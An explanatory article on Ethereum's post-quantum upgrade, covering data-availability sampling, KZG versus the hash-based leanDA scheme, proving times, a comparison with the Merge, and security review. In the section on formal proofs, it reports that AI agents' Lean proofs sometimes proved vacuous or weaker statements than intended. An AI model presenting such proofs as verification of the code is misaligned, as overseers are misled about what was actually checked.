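A rollup publishes blobs so that anyone can work out its users' balances. Suppose its operator claims that Alice has nothing left. She needs the data to check the claim and, on a rollup that allows challenges, to dispute it, usually within a week. The operator could withhold the data, so nodes have to confirm that a blob is available before they accept the block that refers to it.

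When Ethereum introduced blobs in March 2024, every node had to receive all of them (*PANDAS*, 2025). Since December 2025, nodes have downloaded only samples, using a system called PeerDAS (peer data availability sampling). This makes room for up to eight times as much data, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026).

### Four pieces of data become eight

Suppose a blob contains the numbers 3, 2, 7 and 24. The publisher finds the cubic that passes through them at positions 0 to 3, which is

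p(x) = x³ − 2x + 3,

and continues it to positions 4 to 7.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 2 | 7 | 24 | 59 | 118 | 207 | 332 |

Four points determine a cubic, so anyone who has any four of these values can recover the other four. A publisher who wants to hide the data must withhold at least five values. A node that asks for three at random then has at most a 1 in 56 chance of receiving all three and being fooled. Without the extra values, the publisher could make the blob unrecoverable by withholding one of the original four, and a node asking for three would miss the gap a quarter of the time.

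Ethereum does the same on a larger scale, with numbers that wrap around at a large prime. It arranges a block's extended blobs as the rows of a table and divides the table into 128 columns, any 64 of which are enough to rebuild all the data. A node that samples eight columns has about a 1 in 370 chance of accepting data that nobody could rebuild, and thousands of nodes sample different columns.

### What the KZG commitment does

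Samples are useful only if every node knows that its pieces belong to the same blob. KZG provides this with its secret number, here called s. Everyone has the curve points G, sG, s²G and s³G, so the publisher can add them up to get

s³G − 2(sG) + 3G = p(s)G

without learning s. That single point, 48 bytes long, is the commitment.

To show that the piece at position 5 is 118, the publisher uses the fact that p(x) − 118 divides exactly by x − 5:

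x³ − 2x − 115 = (x − 5)(x² + 5x + 23).

The publisher sends the value of the second factor at s as another curve point. A node uses a pairing to check that the equation holds at s. If the publisher had claimed 119, the division would have left a remainder, and no correct calculation would have produced a point that passed the check.

The published points in this example stop at s³G, so a publisher can commit only to a cubic or lower-degree polynomial. Every piece that passes the check must lie on that one curve. The commitment therefore shows, without extra work, that the publisher computed the redundancy correctly, which hash functions can't do.

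### If someone recovered the secret

Many people contributed randomness to s in a public ceremony, and each was supposed to destroy their share. If at least one did, the others can't pool their shares to reconstruct s. But the ceremony also published sG, and a large enough quantum computer could recover s from it by solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* says one honest participant is enough to keep the setup secure even against a quantum computer. That can't be right as it stands, and the same page lists KZG as vulnerable.

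A publisher who knew s could make false pieces pass. Half the nodes might receive 118 for position 5 and the other half 119, with a valid proof for each. The publisher could also send out pieces that lie on no common cubic. Every sample would pass and the block could become final, yet nobody could agree on what the blob contained. Alice could not check her balance, and a dishonest operator might get a false result past the challenge period. Some rollups also use a built-in KZG check to connect their own proofs to a blob, and a forger could connect a proof to data other than what the network received.

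The KZG secret, s, can't be used to sign transactions or access an account, as a stolen account key can, so a forger would have to profit indirectly, through a rollup that trusted the data. But every blob uses the same s, so recovering it once would undermine all of them, and users could not protect themselves by changing keys.

### Why a hash is not enough

A publisher could instead hash the eight pieces, combine the hashes in pairs until one root remains, and publish that root. This binds the publisher to the pieces and leaves no secret for anyone to recover, but it doesn't show that the pieces fit together.

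Suppose the publisher changes the last piece from 332 to 333 before hashing. All eight pieces match the root, so every sample passes. A node that rebuilds the blob from the first four pieces gets 3, 2, 7 and 24. A node that starts from the last four gets −17, −8, 3 and 23. Both nodes followed the rules, but they have different data for the rollup's ledger.

Sampling nodes can't catch an incorrect extension by themselves, because none of them sees the whole blob. The publisher or block builder also has to supply a proof that the extension is correct. A participant in *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH* summarized the replacement as "STARKed Merkelized erasure coded blobs", which means extending the data, committing to it with a tree of hashes, and proving the extension with a hash-based proof.

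### How leanDA works

leanDA, the scheme in the Foundation's fork schedule, follows that outline. The version in *LeanDA* has four steps:

1. A block builder collects the blobs, extends each to twice its length and cuts it into cells, 1,024 per blob in most of the tests.
2. The builder hashes every cell and combines the hashes into one root.
3. Using leanVM, the proving program planned for validators' signatures, the builder proves that the root matches the cells and that every row is a correct extension.
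4. Each node checks the proof, downloads random columns and checks their hashes against the root.

Recomputing each extension inside the proof would be slow, so leanDA checks it at one position instead. In the small example, the values at even positions are 3, 7, 59 and 207, and those at odd positions are 2, 24, 118 and 332. If the extension is correct, both sets lie on the same cubic, and both give 983 when continued to position 10. With 333 in place of 332, the odd set gives about 989.6. Two different cubics can agree at no more than three positions, so a position chosen at random from an enormous range will almost certainly expose an error. leanDA derives the position from a hash of the root, which stops a builder from choosing the data to suit the test.

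The researchers passed over two other post-quantum designs, FRIDA and ZODA, because they lack a property called repairability. With KZG, a node that has rebuilt missing pieces can send them to its neighbors, which can check them against the original commitment. Nodes that at first disagree about whether a blob is available can therefore come to agree. Ethereum's protocol relies on this throughout, and without it developers would have to redesign much of what surrounds the sampling.

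### Proving time

Proof speed limits how much data leanDA can handle. The researchers tested it on a desktop with an Intel Core i9-14900 processor and 32 GiB of memory, and on a faster server. The times below are calculated from their throughput figures for a block of 14 blobs.

| Size of each blob | Total data | Machine | Time to prove | Time until nodes accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 KiB | 4.2 MiB | Desktop | 4.9 to 5.5 seconds | 7.2 to 7.9 seconds |
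| 620 KiB | 8.5 MiB | Desktop | 9.6 seconds | 13.9 seconds |
| 620 KiB | 8.5 MiB | Server | 7.3 seconds | 10.9 seconds |

The larger blobs would take longer than a slot to process on the desktop and almost a whole slot on the server. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because they are based on connections of 50 megabits per second and leave out the delays of passing data from node to node.

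The speed looks adequate for today's traffic. Ethereum's current blobs are 128 KiB each, so 14 of them hold 1.75 MiB, and proving them at the desktop's best rate would take about two seconds. Smaller blobs would be somewhat less efficient because the proof has fixed overhead. Growth is the harder problem, since BlockEden.xyz says full danksharding, the planned successor to PeerDAS, aims for 32 megabytes or more per block. Proving 32 megabytes at the same rate would take roughly 35 seconds. Proving time also rises unevenly with the number of blobs because the proof system pads its work up to certain sizes, and the researchers found a sharp jump at 16 blobs.

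Splitting the proving work might help. Today each publisher signs a commitment to its own blob before sending it to a builder, as a16z crypto's *Data availability sampling and danksharding* explains. In the tested version of leanDA, one builder receives everyone's data and proves all of it. The researchers have considered having publishers prove their own blobs, which would be worthwhile only if the proof and hashes took up less space than the blob. For a 310 KiB blob, the 1,024 cell hashes need 32 KiB, which leaves about 278 KiB for the proof. leanVM's proofs for batches of validators' signatures would fit, but a proof about a blob might be a different size.

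All of these measurements used Poseidon, before the Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256. The two main parts of the computation were Poseidon hashing and the arithmetic that checks the extension. After extension, the 14 larger blobs come to 17 MiB, or about 130,000 Keccak operations at 136 bytes each. Danga reports that leanVM can do 500,000 of these per second, so they would take about a quarter of a second. That is encouraging, but it leaves out the arithmetic and the work of combining the hashes. The speed of the complete scheme won't be known until there is a new benchmark.

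### A machine-checked proof, with a loose bound

leanDA's core has had an unusual amount of formal scrutiny for such an early design. *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA* reports a security proof in the proof-checking language Lean, which AI helped to translate from a human outline. It establishes that a publisher can't open one position to two different values, and can't open a set of pieces that fits no correctly extended blob. The second guarantee rules out the 333 trick.

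Both guarantees assume that the hash commitment and the proof system are secure. The formal proof also doesn't cover leanVM's internals, the particular even-and-odd test that leanDA uses, or any code that nodes would run. A bug in leanVM could still let a false extension through.

The numerical guarantee is weaker than one would like. A wrong row should pass the random test with probability about 1 in 2^136, but for an attacker who can compute 2^64 hashes, the formal argument only limits the chance of success to below roughly 1 in 2^36. The gap may come from the method of proof, and nobody has shown an attack on leanDA that exploits it. A reader pointed out that designers could reduce the random test's error by testing two positions or using larger numbers. They still have to decide which figure to design for, and a more cautious choice would probably increase proving time.

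### What rollups would have to change

Rollups would need to update the software that publishes their blobs and any contract that uses the built-in KZG check. *LeanDA* describes how nodes would verify data but not what would replace that check for contracts. A rollup with a non-upgradeable contract would have to move its users to a new contract.

New blob commitments wouldn't protect a rollup's own proofs, and forging a proof is a more direct way to steal than forging a blob. Suppose a rollup's contract on Ethereum holds 10,000 ether for its users and releases it whenever it receives a valid proof of their balances. If the proof system relies on elliptic curves, someone who broke them could forge a proof that all 10,000 ether belonged to him, and the contract would send it to him.

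Rollups that use STARKs avoid the problem if their proofs rely only on hashes throughout. Some systems instead prove the computation with hashes and then wrap the result in a small elliptic-curve proof that contracts can check cheaply, which makes the wrapper the weak point. Replacing it would mean checking a larger proof on Ethereum, which would cost more until the protocol offers a cheaper way.

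Keys matter just as much. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum site lists the keys of sequencers (the machines that order a rollup's transactions) and administrators, as well as bridges, which move assets between networks. An administrator who can replace a rollup's contract can usually take the money in it, so a rollup with hash-based proofs and an ECDSA administrator key would still be exposed. Rollups can fix much of this before Ethereum changes its blobs, but each must do so separately.

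### Behind the validator and account work

In *lean Ethereum*, Drake (2025) called the data part of the plan "blobs 2.0" and wanted it to offer post-quantum security and more flexible blob sizes. Early in 2026, the Ethereum Foundation described the role of aggregation for blobs as "still being explored" and put post-quantum blobs in M*, a fork after L*. By September, it had placed leanDA sampling in J*, three forks before M*, as part of the fallback.

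The evidence for leanDA is less advanced than the evidence for the new signatures. Several client teams have finalized blocks with leanXMSS, and wallet developers can already check hash-based signatures in ordinary contracts, but leanDA's published results come from single machines with an assumed connection speed. The researchers still planned to try other ways of extending the data and other proof systems, so the version that reaches J* could differ considerably from the one they measured.

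## Is it harder than the Merge?

In 2022 the Foundation called the Merge the most complicated upgrade in Ethereum's history. Four years later, it says the post-quantum upgrade is harder. The Merge teams had some advantages that today's developers lack, but they also faced a few problems that nobody will have to solve again.

### How developers carried out the Merge

The Merge changed who produces Ethereum's blocks and how nodes agree on them. Validators replaced miners, whose computers had competed at heavy calculation. Accounts, balances, contracts and ECDSA signatures did not change. One instruction that contracts had used to read mining difficulty began returning a random number instead, but the Foundation expected no contract to break. Node operators had more to do because each now needed two programs, one for transactions and one for consensus.

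By then the validators had been voting for 21 months on a separate network, the Beacon Chain, which started on 1 December 2020. It could launch once people had deposited 524,288 ether, in 16,384 deposits of 32 ether each (Ryan, 2020, *eth2 quick update no. 21*). The Beacon Chain carried no payments, and its validators voted only on its own blocks. A serious bug could have cost them their deposits, but everyone else's money was still on the old chain. With the Merge, this working system began processing the old chain's transactions.

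Client teams began testing the combination in late 2021. After four short-lived devnets, they opened a longer-lasting public testnet called Kintsugi, which Beiko announced on 20 December (*Announcing the Kintsugi Merge Testnet*, 2021). Bugs in several clients, including a crash in Geth, later split Kintsugi into small chains that each had too few votes to finalize. The teams fixed the bugs and resynchronized nodes until one chain had two-thirds of the votes again. Kintsugi's successor, Kiln, started with miners and switched to validators on 15 March 2022, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Kiln Merge Testnet* (2022).

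Developers next practiced on shadow forks, which are copies of the real network. A few nodes start from the real ledger and follow new rules from a chosen moment, while the main network carries on undisturbed. Fortune (2022) reported that the first mainnet shadow fork, on 11 April, produced and finalized blocks with seemingly minor problems in two clients. A developer called it a huge success, but Fernau, in *Ethereum's Merge Delayed Despite Successful 'Shadow Fork' Test*, reported that the Merge would not happen until some time after July. The seventh attempt went worse, with about 20% of the nodes dropping off at the moment of the switch, according to *Ethereum Mainnet to Undergo Gray Glacier Upgrade Next Wednesday*.

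The long-standing public testnets were the last to switch, starting with Ropsten (Ethereum Foundation, *Ropsten Merge Announcement*, 2022), followed by Sepolia and then Goerli. Goerli switched on 10 August, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation confirms September dates for the Merge*. Notes from the developers' *Merge Testing Calls* put participation on Goerli at 88%, well above the two-thirds needed for finality.

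The Merge took two steps on mainnet. On 6 September, a consensus upgrade called Bellatrix prepared validators to watch for the mined chain to reach a set total of mining work. That total was 58,750,000,000,000,000,000,000 units, roughly the number of hashes miners had to compute after Ethereum's launch. A block number would have been a more predictable trigger, but a minority of miners could have built a rival chain that reached it. In the second step, called Paris, nodes took their next block from a validator once the real chain passed the total. In August the Ethereum Foundation (2022) had set a target of 15 September, give or take a week, and the switch happened that day.

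Client teams were still repairing their software in the final weeks before the Merge. The Ethereum Foundation's *Mainnet Merge Announcement* (2022) told operators to avoid a Geth release with a critical database fault. It also warned that one Lighthouse setting would stop validators from proposing blocks between the Bellatrix and Paris upgrades. The Foundation quadrupled its bug bounties, to as much as $1 million.

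It also kept the Merge small by leaving out everything the transition didn't require. For example, validators couldn't withdraw their deposits until the Shapella upgrade seven months later.

### What the Foundation has published

The Foundation explains fairly briefly why it calls the new upgrade harder than the Merge. According to Basis Desk's summary of *PQAI #0*, the cryptography must change in consensus, accounts and blobs, and larger signatures could strain home validators' hardware. Developers will also have to overhaul smart contracts, multisignature wallets, staking pools and tools that use BLS.

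The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum website, which opened eight months before that post, lists similar difficulties and adds the hundreds of millions of accounts that may have to move and the risk of introducing new bugs. In September the Foundation expected the work to need more people than any earlier series of forks, presumably including those that led to the Merge.

Buterin made a milder comparison in June, after a meeting of researchers in Berlin. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Says Ethereum’s Next Major Upgrade Will Take Three to Four* reports that he called Lean Ethereum the protocol's "third major iteration" and thought it would rival the Merge. But Lean Ethereum covers more than quantum resistance. It also includes faster finality and changes to how Ethereum stores its data. In Drake's 2025 outline, the new cryptography for the execution layer was a way to prove that transactions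 had run correctly. That would help Ethereum grow, but accounts can be safe from quantum computers without it. The difficulty of the upgrade therefore depends partly on how much of this plan is counted as part of it.

The Foundation does not seem to have published a point-by-point comparison with the Merge. The last column of the table shows which points are among its published reasons. The others come from comparing the records and plans of the two projects.

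| | The Merge | The post-quantum upgrade | Foundation's own reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Consensus; accounts and their signatures stayed the same | Consensus, accounts and blobs | Yes |
| Who must act | Node operators, validators and miners | Node operators, validators, account owners, and developers of wallets, contracts and rollups | Yes |
| Forks | Two linked steps, nine days apart | Five in the August plan, or three for the fallback | No |
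| Can the new system run beside the old one first? | Yes, for 21 months | Yes for accounts; possibly for validators | No |
| New cryptography | None at the switch; validators had used BLS since 2020 | New signatures, proofs to compress them, and new blob commitments | Yes |
| Value of all ether | About $201 billion | About $206 billion | No |
| Deadline | One that developers had set and could postpone | The unknown date when someone breaks the curves | Yes |
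| Time available | 21 months from the Beacon Chain's launch | 37 months from the announcement to December 2029, or 25 to December 2028 | Yes |

The dollar values assume 120 million ether in both years. The Defiant gave a price of $1,678 shortly before the Merge, and Basis Desk gave $1,715 on the day of the Foundation's announcement, so the total has hardly changed. But the validators' deposits have grown. *Ethereum just kicked off a critical test that will decide its future* (Locke, 2022) put the money at stake in March 2022 at $26 billion, a figure that makes sense only for the deposits. The 898,286 validators active this August had deposited at least 28.7 million ether, worth about $49 billion at November's price. Neither comparison includes stablecoins and other tokens held on Ethereum, which a thief with stolen account keys could also take.

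Anyone can check most of the rows in the table. The disagreement is about how much each should count.

### Why it may be harder

The best argument for the Foundation's claim is that more people have to act. In 2022 it told ether holders, "you do not have to do anything". This time, owners who do nothing will eventually leave their money exposed.

The network could handle the traffic. If 200 million accounts each made one migration transaction over two years, that would add about 274,000 transactions a day, or 38 per block. Many accounts are empty and needn't move. But developers can't send those transactions for people, and they have no way to contact most owners. Before the Merge in 2022, they could find out whether enough validators were ready, but they may never know why an account owner hasn't migrated.

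By the time of the Merge in September 2022, validators had been combining BLS signatures on the live network, with real deposits, for almost two years. The post-quantum signatures that would replace BLS have run only on devnets. Even after compression, one slot's votes would take up about 100 times as much data as they do now, so developers have to keep the network fast enough while replacing the signatures. The Merge required no comparable increase in the size of a vote.

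A shadow fork would also reveal less than it did in 2022. Developers could copy the ledger, give their test validators leanXMSS keys and see whether blocks became final under real traffic. But the transactions they copied from mainnet would still have ECDSA signatures. To test the new account signatures at full load, they would have to generate artificial transactions, which are unlikely to reproduce all the odd behavior of real wallets and contracts.

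### Why the Merge may have been harder

The Merge required the whole network to change all at once. In August 2022 the Foundation wrote that mainnet "hot-swaps its consensus", and developers could not switch a tenth of the validators first and wait a month. The post-quantum work can instead reach mainnet in pieces. If the registry for validators' new keys has a bug, for example, developers can repair it while BLS votes keep the chain running.

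More stages also mean more chances for something to go wrong. As a hypothetical example, if each of five forks had a 2% chance of causing serious trouble, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 10%, the same as for a single fork with a 10% risk. Splitting up the work therefore helps only if each fork is much safer than a single large one would be, or if failures do less damage. Failures seem likely to do less damage here, since most of the planned forks replace less at once than the Merge did.

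*Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* points out that account owners can switch individually, so accounts give developers the most freedom. If the first thousand users of a new wallet find a fault in it, the others can wait for a better one. By contrast, a mistake in the Merge could have stopped the chain for everybody.

Proof of stake is also already running. To prepare for the Merge, developers had to connect two kinds of software, written by different teams for two separate chains, and design a way for them to exchange blocks. They now have that connection, established test networks and several years' experience of upgrading both sides together. The Merge also ended miners' income from Ethereum on 15 September 2022, and some of them kept a version of the old chain running as EthereumPoW. Nobody makes a living from ECDSA in the same way, although a proposal to freeze old accounts could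 cause an equally bitter dispute.

A running proof-of-stake chain could also provide a rehearsal, as the Beacon Chain did. Validators could sign each vote twice for a year or so, with BLS still deciding which blocks became final and the hash-based votes serving only as a test. By the earlier estimate for 640,000 validators, the BLS votes would add just 1% to the data needed for the hash-based votes. The "heartbeat" planned for the J* fork in August looks like a limited version of this. If developers instead let the hash-based votes decide finality at J*, as the Foundation's later schedule suggests, they will have to run a trial earlier or do without one.

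AI hardly figured in the work on the Merge, but it has already helped translate leanDA's security argument into a machine-checked proof. The Foundation also has a separate project to prove the execution of whole blocks, which it expects to produce formal-verification tools that the post-quantum teams can use. Coding should take less time than it did in 2022. But Daodu reported that Glamsterdam slipped by months in 2026, when developers already had AI tools. Audits and testnet periods also have minimum lengths, and coding tools cannot get absent owners to open their wallets.

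Some of the remaining difficulty is optional. The Merge's developers left out whatever the transition didn't need, whereas the Foundation's September plan puts a probable redesign of consensus in I*, the same fork as the registry of validators' new keys. The Foundation also expects the largest work on a new structure for Ethereum's stored records to begin in that fork. Changing the validators' software once may take less work than changing it twice, which is a reason to combine some of these changes. But developers could make the upgrade easier by limiting its scope as strictly as they did in 2022. Ethlabs' plan for 2027, which puts security ahead of capacity, is closer to that approach.

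The Foundation is probably right that the upgrade as a whole is harder than the Merge, mainly because of the accounts and the contracts that depend on them. Its claim is less convincing for any single fork. Only the fork that switches validators' votes to post-quantum signatures would put the whole network at risk as the Merge did, and a long enough trial could make that switch easier than the Merge was.

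### Whether there is less time

The Merge had its own deadline, the "difficulty bomb", code that gradually made mining harder so that miners couldn't easily stay on the old chain. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum Activates ‘Grey Glacier’ Hard Fork, Merge Likely in September*, a fork in December 2021 postponed the bomb until June 2022, when the community hoped to carry out the Merge. The software wasn't ready in June, and the time between blocks rose to 16 seconds from the usual 12 to 14.

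Developers responded by moving the deadline. *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement* (Beiko, 2022) describes a fork to delay the difficulty bomb by another 700,000 blocks, or about 100 days. Five earlier forks had also delayed it. Missing the date therefore meant that users waited a few seconds longer for each block for a few weeks.

The Foundation has given itself more time than it had for the Merge, which came nine months after the Kintsugi testnet opened. The first devnet with post-quantum signatures started in December 2025, four years before the Foundation's published deadline and three years before Drake's. But the reported target of mid-2028 would leave about 19 months from the November announcement, slightly less than the 21 months between the Beacon Chain's launch and the Merge.

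Those 21 months, however, began with a working system that held real deposits, and no post-quantum equivalent exists yet. Under the August plan, it would arrive with the heartbeat at J*, two forks before the full switch at L*. At the planned pace of one fork every 7.2 months, validators would have about 14 months of live experience with the new system before Ethereum depended on it completely, compared with 21 months for the Merge. A faster schedule would shorten that period further unless developers also introduced the system earlier.

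The more important meaning of the Foundation's claim depends on when somebody breaks elliptic curve cryptography, and nobody knows that date. Drake thinks AI could expose weaknesses within months, according to EconoTimes, while most credible forecasts of a quantum attack fall after 2030. Ethereum will have had far more time than it needed if the curves last until 2035, but if they fail in 2028, even the fallback may be missing. Developers will not be able to postpone an attack the way they postponed the difficulty bomb by 700,000 blocks before the Merge.

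## Speed against bugs: the doubled security team

The Foundation acknowledged in *PQAI #0* that faster development "makes it easier to ship bugs". Basis Desk reports that the Foundation doubled its protocol security team to manage this risk.

### The team

The Foundation doesn't seem to have published a headcount from before or after the change. The only public figure is "~10 people", on a page of the team's website with a 2025 copyright notice. If that was still right in November, the team now has about 20. But the Foundation cut 20% of its workforce in June, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation cuts 20% of its workforce*, and it is unclear whether the extra people are new hires or came from other teams. Unlock Blockchain reported in August that the Foundation was looking for a security researcher to work on AI tools, fuzzing and manual audits.

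Fredrik Svantes leads the team. In May he, Will Corcoran and Kev Wedderburn became the three coordinators of the Foundation's protocol work, as they announced in *Protocol Cluster Updates* (Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik, 2026). He also runs the Trillion Dollar Security project, which Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Names Three New Co-Leads to Major Protocol Cluster* describes as an effort to harden Ethereum for institutions.

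According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Our Responsibilities*, the team manages the bug bounty program, reviews clients and upcoming forks by hand, and coordinates with outside auditors. It also builds fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Client teams fix the bugs the security team finds. Even 20 people would be spread thin, since Ethereum has more than a dozen clients across its two sides, and leanVM and the new signature libraries also need review.

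The Ethereum Foundation also expanded its security team before the Merge, and its *Secured #3* (2022) reported significant growth over the previous year. Geth still published a faulty release shortly before the switch.

### How sound mathematics becomes unsafe code

A security proof for a signature scheme assumes that software follows the scheme exactly. Ordinary tests mostly check that honest users get the right result, so they can miss dangerous departures from the scheme.

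A validator's signing program can use a one-time key twice even when it signs the same vote both times. leanXMSS mixes a random number into each vote before signing it. If the program picks a new number for every request and the connection drops just after it sends a signature, the operator's software may ask it to sign the same vote again. A check against double voting would allow the request because the vote hasn't changed. But the new random number leads to different positions in the key's hash chains, so the two signatures together reveal more of the key's secrets than they should. Both signatures are valid, and the validator would keep working normally.

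Programmers can avoid this by saving the first signature and resending it. They have more room for error with account signatures, as *SPHINCS minus* explains. In the version for hardware wallets, each few-time key has 20 trees of 128 secrets, and a signature reveals one secret from each tree. A second signature from the same key would reveal at most 20 more of the 2,560 secrets, so security declines gradually.

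A bug in a proof checker can be just as hard to notice. For example, a simple program might prove how many validators voted. The prover writes a 1 beside each validator who voted and a 0 beside each one who didn't, then adds up the entries. For every entry b, the checker must enforce b(b − 1) = 0, which holds only if b is 0 or 1. If a programmer forgets this rule, a dishonest prover can write 500 beside one validator, and the checker will accept it as 500 votes. Honest provers write only 0s and 1s, so a devnet with only honest provers could run for a year without exposing the mistake.

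Thieves have already exploited errors in real proof systems. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) dates the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, the sets of rules that such proofs enforce, to 2026. Friendly hackers used one to rescue about $1.5 million, and someone took 5 ether with the other. Neither exploit required new mathematics, because developers had failed to finish the system's initial setup correctly. In June, thieves drained Aztec Connect, a retired rollup, twice within days, taking roughly $2.2 million each time. The second theft relied on a missing rule in a circuit.

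### Proving a property of the signer

A test tries particular inputs, while formal verification can cover every possible one. leanXMSS has 2^32 slots, and a hashed vote can take about 2^256 values, so testing every combination is out of the question. For the signing program, a useful property to prove is that any two signatures it releases for the same slot are identical:

if the program releases σ and τ for slot s, then σ = τ.

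A program with this property could handle each request as follows:

1. Look up the slot in a saved record.
2. If the record has a signature on the same vote, send that signature again.
3. If it has a signature on a different vote, refuse.
4. If it has no signature, make one, save it and then send it.

The proof is short. The record starts empty, and only the last step makes a signature. That step runs only when the slot has no signature, so no slot can get a second one. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of the proof mechanically.

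The argument also assumes that the program handles one request at a time and that the record never loses an entry. An operator who restores yesterday's backup breaks the second assumption, so the theorem, though still true, no longer applies to her machine.

It is easy to choose the wrong property to prove. A programmer might instead prove that the signer never signs two *different votes* for one slot. The faulty signer described earlier satisfies that property, and Lean would accept the proof. Baxevanis (2026) reports in *The triage is the product* that the Foundation's security team kept running into this problem when it used AI agents for formal verification. Some of the agents' proofs only showed statements that were true whatever the code did, and others showed less than the team wanted.

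The same post warns about the label "formally verified". Almost none of the bugs the agents suspected in mature, heavily audited code were confirmed. More were confirmed in code where the proof covered only a model and the deployed program was assumed to match it.

Ethereum's new cryptography has only partial coverage so far.

| Component | Machine-checked proof | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SPHINCS- for accounts | The contracts that check signatures, in Lean 4 | Wallet software that makes keys and signs |
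| leanDA for blobs | The core security argument | leanVM's internals, the test of each extension, and client code |
| leanVM | Unfinished in early November | The complete system |
| leanXMSS for validators | No published proof of the signing software | Signing and the handling of used keys |

These proofs mostly cover the checking of signatures and data, so they would not cover the signer's mistake described above. Drake has promised to verify every implementation from end to end, which would require far more than developers have published. In September, the Ethereum Foundation listed formal verification in the last of its four priority tiers, as a shared tool for its longer-term research. The Foundation will probably have to give it higher priority if Drake is to keep his promise on a shorter schedule.

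### AI as reviewer and attacker

Baxevanis says the security team runs many AI agents on the same code. Some agents propose specific ways it might fail, and others try to make each failure happen. Further agents then recheck the results and discard duplicates. The team counts a bug as real only if someone else can reproduce it against the actual software, and a person makes the final decision.

This process found a serious flaw in the networking software that Ethereum's consensus clients use. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI Agents Found a Real Validator Bug* reports that an attacker could have remotely crashed a validator, which would have stayed offline until its operator restarted it. Developers fixed the flaw before the team disclosed it.

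Most of the agents' other candidate bugs were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. Some reported crashes happened only in versions of the software that nobody runs, and others required values that no attacker could supply. Baxevanis gives no success rate for the Foundation's agents, but mentions an Anthropic system that produced about a thousand reports on Python software. Experts reviewed the top-ranked reports and judged about 86% of them valid.

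The agents were also poor at finding bugs that span several steps, each valid by itself. Reusing a one-time key is one such bug. Baxevanis recommends having agents suggest sequences of actions and running them through conventional test software. Reviewers of leanXMSS should probably do that from the start.

In June the Foundation hired QED, an outside security company. QED's *Building Security Agents for the Ethereum Protocol* (2026) lists five targets for the company's AI agents: the clients Lighthouse, Prysm, Geth and Reth, and the networking library libp2p. The list doesn't include leanVM, where a mistake could eventually affect every validator's vote.

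AI has also made more work for defenders. Consensys's Teku team handles roughly 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year, and according to EconoTimes, that number has risen sharply as AI gets better at finding flaws. Consensys worries that the workload could cause mistakes. The same engineers also have to write and test the post-quantum changes.

Shastry, one of the team's researchers, said in the 2026 talk *Trust No Single Witness* that the Foundation's bug bounty has had a similar flood of reports. AI agents now rate the reports and run the submitted demonstrations on isolated machines, and a person settles doubtful cases. Doubling the team makes sense here because human judgment has become the scarce resource. It helps the client engineers less, because they still have to fix the bugs the larger team confirms.

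Attackers can run the same searches, and they need to find only one bug. Chaliasos cites a count of cryptocurrency hacks that rose from 16 in January 2026 to a record 50 in August. The count doesn't show how many attackers used AI, and Chaliasos's firm sells an AI auditing tool. Still, the conclusion that an old audit offers little protection seems right for software as valuable as Ethereum's. A 2027 audit of leanVM would need to be repeated before the network depended on leanVM, even if the code hadn't changed.

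Chaliasos says experts now also use AI models to write definitions for proofs, suggest intermediate results and fill in routine steps. The proof assistant checks the logic and rejects invalid steps, but people still have to check that the theorem itself was well chosen.

### Several clients, one library

Every night, Shastry's tests run the same transactions through about 80 copies of eight independently written Ethereum clients and compare the results.

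In July 2025, one client team replaced the library it used for some elliptic-curve operations. About 12 hours later, the nightly test found an input that the new code accepted and Geth rejected. On the live network, this disagreement could have split the chain. The team merged a fix within about two days, before the code reached a release. This is encouraging evidence that comparing clients can catch mistakes early, which will matter when all the client teams have to make larger cryptographic changes for the post-quantum upgrade.

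But comparing clients won't reveal a bug they all share, which Shastry calls the most dangerous kind. Such a bug can arise when all the teams misread a specification, or when separately written clients call the same library. If every client used the same leanVM code to check proofs, a bug in that code could make them all accept a false proof.

The damage from a faulty proof checker depends on how much of the staked ether relies on it. If the checker accepts a false proof but validators with less than a third of the stake use it, the others can reject the block and keep finalizing. Between one-third and two-thirds, neither side has enough votes to finalize. Above two-thirds, the validators using the faulty checker can finalize the false result. That can also happen when every client shares a faulty library, even if no client has more than a fifth of the validators.

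There is still a reasonable case for sharing one library. Two independent proof checkers could disagree on mainnet and split the chain, and developers would have to review and verify both. One thoroughly verified library may be safer than several that nobody has had time to finish. But that argument depends on thorough verification, which leanVM doesn't have yet. A second checker would be useful even if it ran only in tests, because the nightly comparisons could then reveal where the two checkers disagree.

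Tests can also check code against the specification instead of against other code. Shastry's team uses language models to turn written specifications into properties that each client must satisfy, including for several elliptic-curve operations. These tests can catch a mistake that every client shares, unless the generated properties contain the same mistake.

### Too early or too late

Suppose that waiting six months for more review would cut the chance of a disastrous bug from 5% to 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show what the argument turns on. Waiting is worthwhile if

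3% × harm from the bug > chance of a break in those months × harm from the break.

If the chance of someone breaking the curves during that time is 1%, waiting is better unless a break would do more than three times as much harm as the bug. At 10%, waiting is better only if the bug would do more than about three times as much harm as the break. Someone who shares Drake's view of AI can therefore favor moving quickly, while someone who expects the curves to last until 2035 favors waiting, even if both agree about the quality of the code.

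Well-tested signatures are useless if they arrive after the thefts, which is an argument for speed. But a bad upgrade could lose people's money years before anyone breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, or even if nobody ever does. In its September priorities, the Foundation ranked "Keep mainnet safe" above all its other work, including the post-quantum forks.

People who favor caution have to say when the code would be ready, since reviewers can always ask for another six months. Review results can help them decide. If fresh reviewers with new tools keep finding serious bugs in leanVM, it isn't ready, regardless of the schedule. Further delay becomes less useful once several independent groups have searched hard and found nothing. Baxevanis similarly says that a thorough search that finds nothing is a real result.

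Developers could also limit the damage from bugs by having nodes, for a transitional period, count a vote only if it had both a valid BLS signature and a valid hash-based one. A checker that accepted false proofs would not by itself let anyone fake votes, as long as the elliptic curves behind BLS remained unbroken. But if the new software stopped working, votes would stop counting and the chain would stop finalizing.

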